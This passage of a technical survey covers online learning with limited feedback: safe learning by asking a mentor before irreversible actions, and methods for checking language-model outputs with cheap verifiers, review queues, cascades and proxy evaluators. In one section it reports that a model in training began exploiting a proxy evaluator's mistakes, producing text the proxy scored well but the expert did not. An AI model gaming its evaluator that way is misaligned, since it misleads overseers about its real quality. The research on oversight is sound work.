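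The method is Thompson sampling. For each payment, the company draws one set of weights from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if those weights were correct. This works here, unlike in the label-efficient game, because investigating is the best action whenever fraud is likely enough. A company that is unsure of the weights will therefore sometimes draw a set under which investigating is best.

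Grant and Leslie prove that Thompson sampling has regret of order √(dT log T), averaged over the prior. The known bound for CBPSide, the older method based on confidence intervals, is of order d² × log T × √T. With ten features (d) and a million payments (T), and ignoring constants, the Thompson sampling bound is about 11,800, while the CBPSide bound exceeds the number of payments. This comparison somewhat favors Thompson sampling, because CBPSide's bound holds for every set of weights and not just on average.

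The exact beliefs are also too hard to compute, so any real system must sample from an approximation. Grant and Leslie's approximate version outperformed existing methods on simulated data, but they note that in some simple bandit problems, even a small constant error in the approximation can make regret grow in proportion to T.

### Applicants who change their features

People who know that a system will use their data to make a decision about them may alter that data. Harris, Podimata and Wu (2023) study this in *Strategic Apple Tasting*. Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone with a credit score of at least 600, and applicants can raise their score by up to 20 points without becoming better borrowers. If the bank sets its cutoff at 620, everyone with a true score of 600 or more can still get a loan, and nobody else can.

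Learning from the loans is the harder problem for the bank. An applicant who reports exactly 620 may have any true score from 600 to 620, so his repayment record is misleading. An applicant who reports 650 had no reason to exaggerate, so the bank can safely learn from his record.

Regret is measured against the best fixed policy if all applicants were honest. When T applicants are drawn at random from a fixed population, the regret is of order √T, ignoring logarithms. When an opponent chooses the applicants, the bound rises to order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), where d is the number of features. For a million applicants, this expression equals 10,000 with one feature and about 316,000 with ten.

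### Predictions with several answers

Errors can also stay hidden when the learner always sees the outcome. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), Vanessa Kosoy considers rules that allow several answers to a question. For example, a rule might list the faults a machine could develop next. The learner gives its own list, which is wrong if it omits the fault that occurs or includes one that the true rule excludes.

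If the learner lists only a jam, it sees its error when a leak occurs. If it lists both a jam and a leak, and a jam occurs, it doesn't find out whether a leak was possible. A list that is too long can therefore be wrong repeatedly without the learner noticing, like a false rejection in apple tasting. Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the lowest number of errors a learner can guarantee is again constant, of order √T or of order T, depending on the class of rules.

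## Asking for help when an error cannot be undone (from 2024)

A learner with low regret can still make many errors, as long as they are rare on average. That is not good enough when a single error can end the sequence. Suppose an AI system controls the relief valve of a chemical tank. Each round, it reads a pressure between 0 and 1 and either opens the valve or keeps it closed. Opening it at the wrong moment releases toxic gas, and keeping it closed at the wrong moment bursts the tank. A 0.1% chance of disaster per round would be excellent by the standards of earlier sections, but the chance of getting through 10,000 rounds would then be 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%.

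Lowering the average risk per round as the sequence gets longer doesn't help unless the average falls fast enough for the total risk to shrink too. If the average falls as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, it is 1% over 10,000 rounds and 0.1% over a million, so the sum of the risks rises from 100 to 1,000. To have a 99% chance of surviving a million rounds, the system needs an average risk of about one in 100 million per round.

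Random review can't prevent an irreversible error, because the reviewer sees the error only after it has happened. For this reason, the low-stakes argument excludes decisions that could cause such errors. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead let the system ask a mentor before it acts.

### The chance of surviving every round

In their model, the payoff of an action is the chance that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs of all rounds gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and regret compares these products:

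Regret = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the learner's payoffs)

If an engineer would have a 99.9% chance of running the tank for a million rounds without a disaster, and the system has a 99% chance, the regret is 0.9 percentage points.

When the system asks for help, the mentor shows what he would do and the system does it. The mentor follows a fixed policy, which need not be the best one. The system learns only from the mentor's answers. It never sees the payoffs, because in practice people see only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

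Plaut and colleagues require both the regret and the share of rounds in which the system asks for help to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. A system that plans for a longer run has to be more careful from the start so that its total risk by the end is lower. This doesn't mean that risk disappears during the run.

How useful the guarantee is depends on how good the mentor is. If the engineer himself would almost certainly burst the tank, the system can easily do as well as he would, but that is worthless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that where no nearly safe mentor exists, it may be better not to use such a system.

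### Why rare requests fail in general

The system needs a way to apply an answer to inputs it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If two inputs are a distance D apart, then using the mentor's action for one on the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L × D, for some constant L. With L = 1, copying what the engineer did at a reading 0.001 away adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk.

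This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the system asks for help tends to zero, the worst-case regret tends to 1. In that worst case, the system almost certainly causes a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof divides the range of readings into equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides whether opening or closing is the safe action. The other action is harmless at the section's edges and most dangerous in the middle, where its risk is as high as local generalization allows. An answer in one section gives no information about the others.

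Suppose there are a million random readings, 20,000 sections and 10,000 requests, with L = 1. The system can ask for help in at most half of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it is wrong in about 250,000 rounds. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 80,000, so the system has about a 4% chance of surviving. If it asks in 0.1% of rounds instead of 1%, and the opponent uses 2,000 sections, that chance is practically zero. If it asks in 10% of rounds, and the opponent uses 200,000 sections, the chance is about 73%. These figures depend on the share of rounds with a request and not on T, so a longer run doesn't allow the system to ask in a smaller share of rounds.

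The opponent must avoid using too few sections or too many. With only 10,000, the system could ask for help once in each. With a million, the risk of a wrong action is never more than 1 in 2 million, and even a system that was always wrong would survive with a probability of at least 61%. The theorem holds even if the system is given L and all the readings in advance.

### Asking about unfamiliar inputs

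The construction needs a mentor whose action in one section has nothing to do with his action in the next. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result by ruling such mentors out. They assume the following:

- The mentor's policy belongs to a class that the system knows and could learn if errors were not fatal. If the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, an opponent may choose every input. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must be partly random, so that the opponent can't concentrate them on a few points.
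- Local generalization holds for some L, which the system needn't know.
- The system can measure how far a new input is from earlier ones.

The algorithm combines exponential weights with a test for unfamiliar inputs. With two actions, each round goes as follows:

1. With probability p, the system asks the mentor, takes his action and lowers the weight of every candidate policy that would have acted differently.
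2. Otherwise, it draws a policy with probability proportional to its weight and notes the action that this policy proposes.
3. It searches its memory for the nearest input on which the mentor chose that same action. If this input is within a distance r, the system takes the proposed action.
4. If not, it asks the mentor, takes his action, and stores the input and the answer in its memory.

In step 3, the system looks only at past inputs with the same action. Suppose it proposes to open the valve at a reading of 0.52. If the lowest reading at which it has seen the engineer open the valve is 0.9, it asks for help, even if it has seen him keep the valve closed at 0.52 many times.

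The total added risk is at most the number of errors times L × r. The weights limit how many errors there are, and the distance test limits how much risk each one adds.

For a million rounds, 16 candidate policies and L = 1, the theorem's settings are p = 10% and r = 0.0001. The system makes at most (2 ln 16)/p² = 555 errors, so the total added risk is at most 5.5%. It makes about 100,000 random requests. The distance test adds at most about 20,000, because the system tracks the two actions separately and, for each, no more than 10,000 readings between 0 and 1 can be more than 0.0001 apart. Rounds in which the proposed action was wrong add at most 555 more. In all, the system asks in at most about 12% of rounds.

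For inputs with n features, ignoring logarithmic factors, the added risk is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of requests is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With more than two actions, the system runs one copy of the algorithm per action, which multiplies both bounds by the number of actions.

Local generalization can also make a problem easier than it is in ordinary online learning. Suppose the engineer opens the valve when the reading is above some real-valued cutoff. As with the bank's cutoffs, an opponent can force a number of errors proportional to T, but he does so by sending readings closer and closer to the cutoff, where errors add hardly any risk.

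Plaut and colleagues give a separate method for this case. The system divides the range of readings into short intervals, asks for help once in each, and reuses that answer throughout the interval. When an interval has received many readings, the system splits it in two and asks again in the half without an answer. With L = 1, a million rounds and initial intervals about 0.00003 wide, the added risk is at most 0.4%, and the system asks at most about 158,000 times.

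Without local generalization, a single deviation from the mentor could lead to certain catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues show that no system can then be safe if the share of rounds in which it asks for help shrinks to zero, even with a finite VC dimension and partly random inputs.

### When actions change what comes next

In the 2024 model, the mentor and the system face the same inputs, and the only goal is survival. A system that opens a valve only when it must may be safe but useless. Plaut and colleagues left open whether a system could also earn a high reward when its actions determine which situations it faces later.

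In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that a system can learn safely by asking for help, even when errors can't be undone. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two actions, one leading to heaven and the other to hell, with no way back from either. A system that can't ask for help has no basis for choosing. Some earlier definitions of regret don't capture this failure because they compare the system with the best policy in the situations it has reached. All actions are equally bad in hell, so a system that ends up there has no further regret. The 2025 paper compares the system's rewards with those the mentor would have earned on its own path, so a system that ends up in hell has a regret of T − 1 over T steps.

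The proof turns a guarantee of safety into one about reward without changing the algorithm. Suppose the total chance that the system's errors divert it from the path the mentor would have taken is at most 0.4%. Each round's reward is between 0 and 1, so over a million rounds the system loses at most about 4,000 in reward on average. In general, the regret is at most T + 1 times the total added risk. The total risk therefore has to shrink to zero as T grows, because if it only stayed bounded, the regret could grow in proportion to T.

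Local generalization must also hold for how the situation changes. If the system copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the probabilities of what happens next must be nearly the same as if it had done what the mentor would do now.

The 2025 paper also lowers the bound on errors. Because one candidate policy always matches the mentor, a single error rules out a candidate, as in Helmbold and Panizza's work. In the valve example, the system then makes at most (log₂ 16)/p = 40 errors, compared with the older bound of 555. With about the same number of requests, the limit on the added risk falls from 5.5% to 0.4%.

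For n features, both the average regret per round and the share of rounds with a request fall as T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Features | After a million rounds | Rounds until it falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

The rate is slow because the system has to ask for help throughout the input space, and the number of points needed to fill that space grows exponentially with the number of features. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but they expect that starting with a set of examples from the mentor could greatly reduce the number of requests.

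A mentor may also be too expensive or unavailable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a system that can only follow a given policy or do nothing. It experiments only where the input is familiar enough that an error can't be catastrophic. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its average regret tends to zero. If every input is far from anything familiar, no method succeeds, because there is no safe place to start experimenting.

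### Earlier methods and what they assume of the mentor

Two earlier methods use a set of hypotheses, rather than similarity, to decide when to ask for help. They ask when the hypotheses not yet ruled out don't determine what to do.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) defines a trap as a situation that permanently destroys value. Many standard methods explore at random and so eventually enter every trap they come across. Kosoy's agent can hand any round to an advisor, who acts in its place. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. At regular intervals, the agent draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers, and otherwise it delegates. Such actions are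 safe because the advisor never enters a trap.

The advisor must also take the best action with at least some small probability, but can otherwise choose among the safe actions at random. The agent can therefore become much better than its advisor, whereas Plaut and colleagues' system only comes close to matching its mentor.

For a planning horizon of H rounds and N hypotheses, Kosoy's regret bound grows as N^(3/2) H^(3/4) and the number of delegations as N^(3/2) H^(1/4). For a million rounds, the powers of H are about 31,600 and 32. With 16 hypotheses, N^(3/2) is 64, which raises the regret bound above two million, more than any agent could lose in a million rounds.

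Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an agent that imitates a demonstrator who may act at random. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If one model predicts that the engineer will open the valve with probability 90% at the current reading, and another predicts 60%, the agent opens the valve with probability 60%, keeps it closed with probability 10% and asks with probability 30%. It doesn't ask when the models agree.

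The agent soon asks much less often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also give an upper limit on the probability of an event with the imitator in control, if that event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in control throughout. The limit does not depend on a reward or a list of dangers, so it covers disasters that nobody has described to the agent.

| Method | Assumption about the mentor | What else it needs | What it guarantees |
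|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action | a finite list of hypotheses, one of them true | reward close to the best possible |
| Imitation | may be random and need not be safe | a set of models that includes the demonstrator | a limit on events that are unlikely under the demonstrator |
| Asking about unfamiliar inputs | follows a fixed policy from a learnable class and need not be safe | a reliable measure of similarity | safety and reward close to the mentor's |

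Plaut and colleagues avoid Bayesian methods because these need a prior that includes the truth, or something close to it, and because the updated beliefs are often too hard to compute. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) continues the Bayesian approach with an agent that hands control to one of several mentors when its own estimate of future reward falls too low. Over the first T rounds, the agent does about as well as the best mentor except in a number of rounds that grows slightly faster than T^(2/3), which is 10,000 when T is a million.

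Assuming that the engineer follows a fixed policy is a strong assumption, because he must give the same answer to the same reading on the first request and on the hundred-thousandth. If he is tired and once says "keep it closed" at a dangerous pressure, the system stores that answer. Keeping the valve closed then counts as familiar at nearby readings, so the distance test no longer makes the system ask for help there.

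### An input that looks familiar

The most doubtful assumption is that similar inputs call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues consider a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps for spots larger than 3 mm, measuring similarity by size fails. They reply that a better description of the image would place the two spots far apart, and that the system doesn't need this description, only a way to detect unfamiliar inputs. But the detector must then treat a 0.1 mm difference as large here and small elsewhere, so someone has to build knowledge of the danger into it. They acknowledge that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector, which nobody knows how to build.

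In the valve example, the detector could miss a change of chemical. Suppose a supplier delivers a new chemical that explodes at a pressure where the old one was harmless. The engineer has read the label and would open the valve. But the system's only input is the pressure, and the engineer kept the valve closed earlier at almost exactly this reading, so the system keeps it closed without asking for help.

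If the new chemical left the reading unchanged, no value of L would satisfy the assumption, because the same input would need two different actions. If the chemical shifted the reading by 0.00005 and the wrong action had a 10% risk of an explosion, L would have to be at least 2,000. The 0.4% limit on the added risk would then become 800%, which guarantees nothing.

Random requests for help offer little protection because, with p = 10%, the system has a 90% chance of acting on the first such reading without asking. In the support-ticket example, a minimum rate of random checks let the learner recover after some errors, but here the first error may destroy the tank.

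The company could give the system more information, such as the tank's temperature, so that a dangerous batch stands out. This makes the system safer only if the new measurement reflects the danger. It also means the system needs many more answers to become familiar with the possible inputs. At a spacing of 0.0001, covering all pressures takes about 10,000 answers for each action, while covering all combinations of pressure and temperature takes on the order of 100 million.

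## Expert answers on demand and the checking of language-model outputs (from 2024)

The engineer in the valve example answers before the system acts, so his answer prevents an error and the system also learns from it. The system can learn from a check in label-efficient prediction too, but that check comes after the output has gone out, too late to prevent an error. This difference matters even when no single error is catastrophic. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) works out how far regret falls if the learner can find out the best action in advance in k of its T rounds.

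### What an answer in advance is worth

Their example is a platform that decides whether to flag posts as harmful and can send at most k of them to human reviewers. For those posts, it learns the best action before it acts, and takes it. The regret it can guarantee depends on what it sees in the other rounds:

- If it sees the losses of all actions after every round, the lowest regret is of order min(√T, T/k).
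- If it sees losses only in the rounds with a query, the lowest regret is of order min(T/√k, T²/k²).

For a million rounds, ignoring constants, this gives:

| Queries | Losses visible in every round | Losses visible only in queried rounds | Same number of checks after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 3,162 |

Without queries, the regret under full feedback would be 1,000. When the learner sees feedback only on the rounds it queries, the first 10,000 queries give no better regret rate than checking outputs after release. Beyond that point, making ten times as many queries reduces the regret by a factor of 100.

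It is surprising that a few queries can divide the regret by ten, since each prevents at most one error. Suppose the questions are yes/no and the best of N rules makes D errors. With full feedback and learning rate η, exponential weights makes at most

(D + (ln N)/η) / (1 − η)

errors on average. If the learner also queries k random rounds, it avoids a share k/T of these errors, which multiplies the total by 1 − k/T. With η = k/T, the two factors cancel. The learner then makes at most D + (T ln N)/k errors, so its regret is at most (T ln N)/k.

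In the running example with 16 rules, suppose the best rule makes 200,000 errors in a million rounds. With 10,000 queries, η is 0.01, about twice the usual rate. Reacting this strongly to noise adds about 2,000 errors, but the queries prevent about as many. This leaves only the 277 errors that come from not knowing at the start which rule is best, compared with the usual bound of 1,177.

If the learner sees losses only in queried rounds, it must count each one T/k times, which makes the estimates noisier. It lowers η to (k/T)², and the bound becomes (T² ln N)/k², or twice that if the learner must never exceed its budget. For a fixed audit rate k/T, this bound doesn't grow with T. At a 1% rate, it is about 55,500 extra errors, even for 100 million outputs. The bound for checks after release is 235,000 for that many outputs and grows with T.

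Part of this improvement comes from comparing the learner, which has a reviewer, with a best rule that has none. If someone also corrected the best rule's answers in k random rounds, the learner's worst-case regret against it would again be of order √T under full feedback. With full feedback, the queries make up for the errors the learner makes while looking for the best rule, but they don't help it find that rule sooner.

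### Cheap verifiers and an occasional trusted answer

A service that checks language-model outputs often has a cheap but unreliable way to check them, such as asking a small model whether an answer is correct. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, study a system that has several such verifiers and can also buy a trusted verdict. For each answer, it does the following:

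1. It picks one verifier, using exponential weights, and gets a score for the answer.
2. It combines this score with the share of the generator's other answers to the same question that agree with this one.
3. It accepts the answer if the combined score is above an upper threshold and rejects it if the score is below a lower one.
4. If the score lies in between, it buys the trusted verdict and follows it.
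5. It also buys the verdict for a small random share of the answers it accepts or rejects, but doesn't change those decisions.

The checks in step 4 prevent errors, while those in step 5 only provide feedback for learning. Without step 5, the system might never get evidence that its upper threshold was too low, just as the screening system in apple tasting got none about the good applications it rejected.

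Each trusted verdict triggers an importance-weighted update to the chosen verifier's thresholds. Hajihashemi and Shen prove that the rates of false acceptances and false rejections stay close to user-set targets for any sequence of questions, and that the permitted excess over those targets shrinks as each verifier handles more answers. If q is the lowest probability of requesting a trusted verdict, the regret from choosing among K verifiers is at most of order √(TK ln K / q), ignoring the verifiers' prices. Checking at random a quarter as often therefore doubles this bound, as in random review.

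In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini gave five answers to each of 200 to 600 problems per dataset. The two verifiers were small Qwen models that cost 0.1 and 0.2 per answer, and a trusted verdict cost 1. It came from GPT-4o for the MATH and TriviaQA questions and from a grading program for the rest. The target for both error rates was 20%:

| Questions | Answers with a trusted verdict | Total cost per answer | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted with either verifier alone |
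|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 20% | 0.31 | 16% | 77% and 58% |
| ZebraLogic puzzles | 25% | 0.37 | 18% | 56% and 84% |
| TriviaQA | 17% | 0.28 | 20% | 40% and 33% |
| DeepMind algebra | 15% | 0.26 | 14% | 48% and 26% |

The system therefore used between 26% and 37% of the resources that a trusted verdict on every answer would have required. It also solved more problems than either verifier alone, for example 73% of the MATH problems compared with 68% and 70%. In a further test on MATH, where easy and hard problems alternated at different speeds, it requested trusted verdicts for only 10% to 13% of answers.

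On three of the four datasets, the method bought more trusted verdicts than the larger verifier did alone, but saved money by often using the cheaper verifier. Hajihashemi and Shen attribute the improvement to the combination of choosing verifiers, adjusting their scores and buying verdicts selectively, so the comparison doesn't show how much the choice of verifier contributes. With a false-acceptance rate of 16%, the method still accepted about one in six wrong answers.

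### Reviewers who have a queue

Human reviewers can't always answer at once. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), a system either releases a language model's answer or places the question in a queue for a reviewer, who always gives the right answer. The system receives the model's confidence level, on a scale with K levels, but can learn how often the model is right at each level only from completed reviews.

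In the experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The reviewer finished a question in 35% of rounds, and the queue held up to eight questions. A question that joined an empty queue waited an average of about 1.9 rounds after the one it arrived in, which raised the total penalty for reviewing it to about 0.31. The system should therefore never send an answer for review if it is more than 69% likely to be right. When the queue is longer, a new question also delays later ones, so the best threshold is lower.

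Saketos and colleagues' algorithm, KL-PBD, estimates the model's accuracy at each level as the lowest value that fits the completed reviews, then follows the policy that would be best if those estimates were correct. The estimates start at zero, so the algorithm defers many questions at first and quickly learns which levels are reliable. A system that used the average instead could overestimate a level's accuracy after a few lucky answers. It would then release all answers at that level and never collect the reviews needed to correct the estimate.

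If the accuracy at every level is at least γ away from the threshold, the regret is of order (K log T)/γ. In the worst case it is of order √(KT), ignoring logarithms. The regret is relative to a system that knows the accuracies but has the same queue, so it doesn't include losses caused by a poor confidence signal.

The system needs about log T reviews even at levels where the model is reliable. Suppose the threshold is 70% and the model is right 90% of the time at some level. A level with an accuracy just below 70% could also be right 90% of the time for a while by luck. If the system stopped reviewing after such a run, it would release bad answers for the rest of the sequence, at a total loss proportional to T. To keep the expected loss small, it must continue reviewing until the chance of such a run is about 1/T. After n reviews, that chance is roughly exp(−0.116 × n), where 0.116 is the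 relative entropy between accuracies of 90% and 70%, a measure of how easy they are to tell apart. The system therefore needs about (ln T)/0.116 reviews, which is 119 for a million questions and 178 for a billion.

If the accuracy were 75%, the system would need about 2,240 reviews for a million questions, because 75% is much harder to tell from 70%. Saketos and colleagues prove that any method needs this many reviews if its regret is to grow more slowly than any power of T for all possible accuracies. Levels below the threshold need no extra reviews for learning, because the system defers those questions anyway.

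The experiments used two Qwen3 models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and NuminaMath, and one set of medical exam questions, MedMCQA. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of its answers that agreed. In each of 100 runs, the researchers drew 100,000 questions at random from a dataset. On the mathematics problems, a system that used this share as its estimate of the model's accuracy, without any learning, did about as well as KL-PBD. On the medical questions, the share was nearly useless. The larger model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed, and the system without learning had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning method.

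A version of KL-PBD with a less cautious confidence bound did best in all six tests. The experiments satisfied the theorem's main assumption because the questions were drawn independently from a fixed set, but questions from real users might not satisfy it. Saketos and colleagues report regret, not how many reviews the system saved. The reviewer could complete only about 35% of the questions.

### A cascade that checks only when it is unsure

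*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) adds a stage between the first model and the person. A small model answers first. If its confidence is too low, a larger model answers instead, and if the uncertainty is still too high, the question goes to a human. The system receives the right answer only when the question reaches the human.

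The system sets its thresholds to minimize the sum of the error rate, the computing cost and 0.1 times the share of questions it sends to the human. Computing cost aside, a question is therefore worth sending to the human when the chance of an error is above 10%. After every batch of feedback, the system adjusts the thresholds by gradient descent. It starts with confidence scores that the researchers calibrated on 100 labelled questions.

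The experiments used Llama models with one billion and eight billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. On two sets of school science questions and on MedMCQA, the cascade had a lower total cost than either model alone with the option of asking a human. The result was unclear on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. Fanconi and van der Schaar call the total cost "regret", but they don't subtract the cost of a best policy from it or prove a theorem about it.

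The cascade's larger model can judge a small model's answer with less computing than it would need to write its own. In another test of the confidence scores, the cascade more than doubled the accuracy gained per unit of computing, compared with always using the larger model, on the easier science questions, but showed no clear gain on the medical questions.

KL-PBD collects extra answers when it has little evidence, and Hajihashemi and Shen's system makes random checks. The cascade does neither, so it can't detect when the calibration is wrong for some kind of question and the model is confidently mistaken about it.

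### Going back to earlier answers

When outputs are checked after release, the system doesn't have to check the latest one. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) consider a service that sends each of T prompts to one of K language models and can check m of them, choosing any earlier prompt for each check. A prompt is described by d numbers, and the expected quality of a model's answer is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights.

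The service makes its checks at regular intervals, each time choosing the past prompt that would most reduce its uncertainty about the weights. If it always checked the current prompt, an opponent could send one type of prompt in the rounds with a check and a different type in all the others. Ignoring logarithms, the regret is of order dT/√m when each check reveals how well all K models would have answered, and dT√(K/m) when it reveals only the quality of the answer the service gave. Wei and colleagues also prove a lower bound for the first case that is smaller by a factor of √d. The dependence on m is the same as in label-efficient prediction.

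They tested this on 60,000 prompts from the Nectar dataset, with six models and 40 numbers per prompt. These are the regrets:

| Checks | All six scores revealed | All six scores, current prompts only | One score revealed | One score, current prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 632 | 3,583 | 3,790 |
| 5,000 | 214 | 219 | 2,296 | 3,021 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 76 | 1,568 | 2,091 |

Looking back reduced regret by a quarter at 5,000 and 20,000 checks when each check revealed only one score, but made almost no difference when each revealed all six. The simpler method had lower regret at 1,000 and 2,000 checks, although Wei and colleagues describe their own method as consistently better. That difference was about as large as the variation between runs.

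A check that reveals all six scores takes six times as many judgments as one that reveals a single score, but the judgments were more effective when grouped this way. Regret was 673 with 6,000 grouped judgments and 1,839 with 10,000 single judgments.

The theory explains little of these results. For 1,000 checks, dT/√m is about 76,000, which is more than the number of prompts. Making 20 times as many checks should reduce the regret by a factor of about 4.5, but the regret fell by a factor of 9 with all six scores and only 2.3 with one. The scores were GPT-4's ratings, stored in the dataset, and the researchers didn't check whether they are close to a weighted sum of the 40 numbers.

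### Training with fewer labels

The same question arises when the reviewer's answers train the language model itself. *Optimal Budgeted Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a sequence of multiple-choice questions and lets the learner request at most B correct answers. For each option, the learner computes a range of plausible scores. It requests the answer if the distance from the top of the highest range to the bottom of the lowest exceeds c/√(1 + q), where q is the number of answers requested so far and c is a constant. This is only a rough test of uncertainty, because the distance is also large when the learner is sure that one option is much better than another.

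Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 10,000 MedQA questions:

| Share of labels used | Accuracy on the test questions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 59.2% |
| 50% | 58.3% |
| 25% | 57.2% |
| 10% | 55.9% |

With a tenth of the labels, the model kept 94% of its accuracy. These results don't show whether a random tenth would have done as well. With all the labels, ordinary training reached 59.8%, slightly better than the new method. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues report MedQA accuracies of 38.1% with all labels and 34.8% for the budgeted version, and they don't explain the difference.

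On artificial data that fit the theory's linear model, regret over 20,000 rounds was about 49 when the method chose a tenth of the labels, 457 when a tenth were chosen at random, and 40 when all the labels were used.

The regret bound given by Wang and colleagues is not reliable. Ignoring logarithms, it is √(dB) + c√B, which would mean that a learner has a better guarantee when it buys fewer labels and no regret when it buys none. The mistake seems to come from undercounting the rounds without a label. Each such round can add up to c/√(1 + q) to the regret, and many may fall between two purchases, but the proof includes only about one per purchase. Counting them all gives a term of order cT/√B, which falls as the learner buys more labels, as in label-efficient prediction.

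### Training a substitute for the reviewer

One of the Arbital essays suggested training an evaluator to predict human ratings, so that it could rate every output. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested a version of this on tasks that have no right answer to look up. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert and gave each text a written assessment and a score out of 100.

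The evaluator, or proxy, starts as a copy of the model in training. The model trains on the proxy's scores until it begins to exploit the proxy's mistakes, producing texts that the proxy likes and the expert doesn't. The researchers then collect new assessments from the expert, update the proxy and continue. Ye and Benton compared the result with training directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 assessments and raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table gives the share of this improvement that each method achieved:

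| Proxy | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not updated | 8% | 39% |
| With the expert's guidance in its prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer assessments | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Trained on the expert's assessments | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

For research plans, putting guidance in the prompt worked no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. This method used most of its assessments to choose between prompts and detect when the model had begun to exploit the proxy. Training the proxy on the full written assessments worked much better, but a proxy trained only on the scores was much easier to exploit.

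### How much review the methods saved

The savings are hard to compare because each study used a different baseline:

| Study | Review used | Result | Baseline | Source of the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hajihashemi and Shen | 15–25% of answers | 26–37% of the cost of full review | each verifier alone | GPT-4o or a grading program |
| Saketos and colleagues | at most about 35% of questions | lowest regret in all six tests | methods that learn differently or not at all | stored answers |
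| Fanconi and van der Schaar | only uncertain questions | lower total cost on three of four datasets | each model alone | stored answers |
| Wei and colleagues | 1.7–33% of prompts | up to a quarter less regret | checks on current prompts only | stored ratings by GPT-4 |
| Wang and colleagues | 10% of labels | 94% of the accuracy with all labels | training on all labels | stored exam answers |
| Ye and Benton | 5–33% of assessments | 80–100% of the improvement | training on the expert's scores | a stronger Claude model |

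Three of the studies also compared less review with full review. On a second dataset, RouterBench, Wei and colleagues found that a learner with feedback in every round had the lowest regret. The two studies on training suggest that a tenth of the usual review can train a model nearly as well, but neither shows that this is due to careful selection of what to review. Ye and Benton found that selecting the texts on which the proxy's scores varied most, or on which it disagreed most with the expert, was no better than selecting at random. Wei and colleagues' selection of informative prompts helped only when a check revealed a single score. In Wang and colleagues' test, the tenfold advantage over labelling at random comes from artificial data for which the learner's measure of uncertainty was correct by construction. A language model's confidence is often a poor guide to its errors, as the MedMCQA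 results show, and selecting by confidence may then be no better than selecting at random.

These experiments used stored answers in place of human reviewers. Stored answers are always available and never change, whereas people are slower and make mistakes. Random mistakes do limited harm when a check comes after release. If a reviewer gives the wrong verdict on 5% of yes/no questions, the difference between two rules' error rates looks 10% smaller than it is, and the learner needs somewhat more checks. When the reviewer's answer replaces the system's, each mistake reaches the user. Suppose the best rule is wrong on 2% of a million questions and the reviewer on 5%. With 100,000 best-action queries, the reviewer makes 5,000 errors where the rule would have made 2,000, so the queries add 3,000 errors. With a perfect reviewer and 16 rules, the bound on total regret is only 28.
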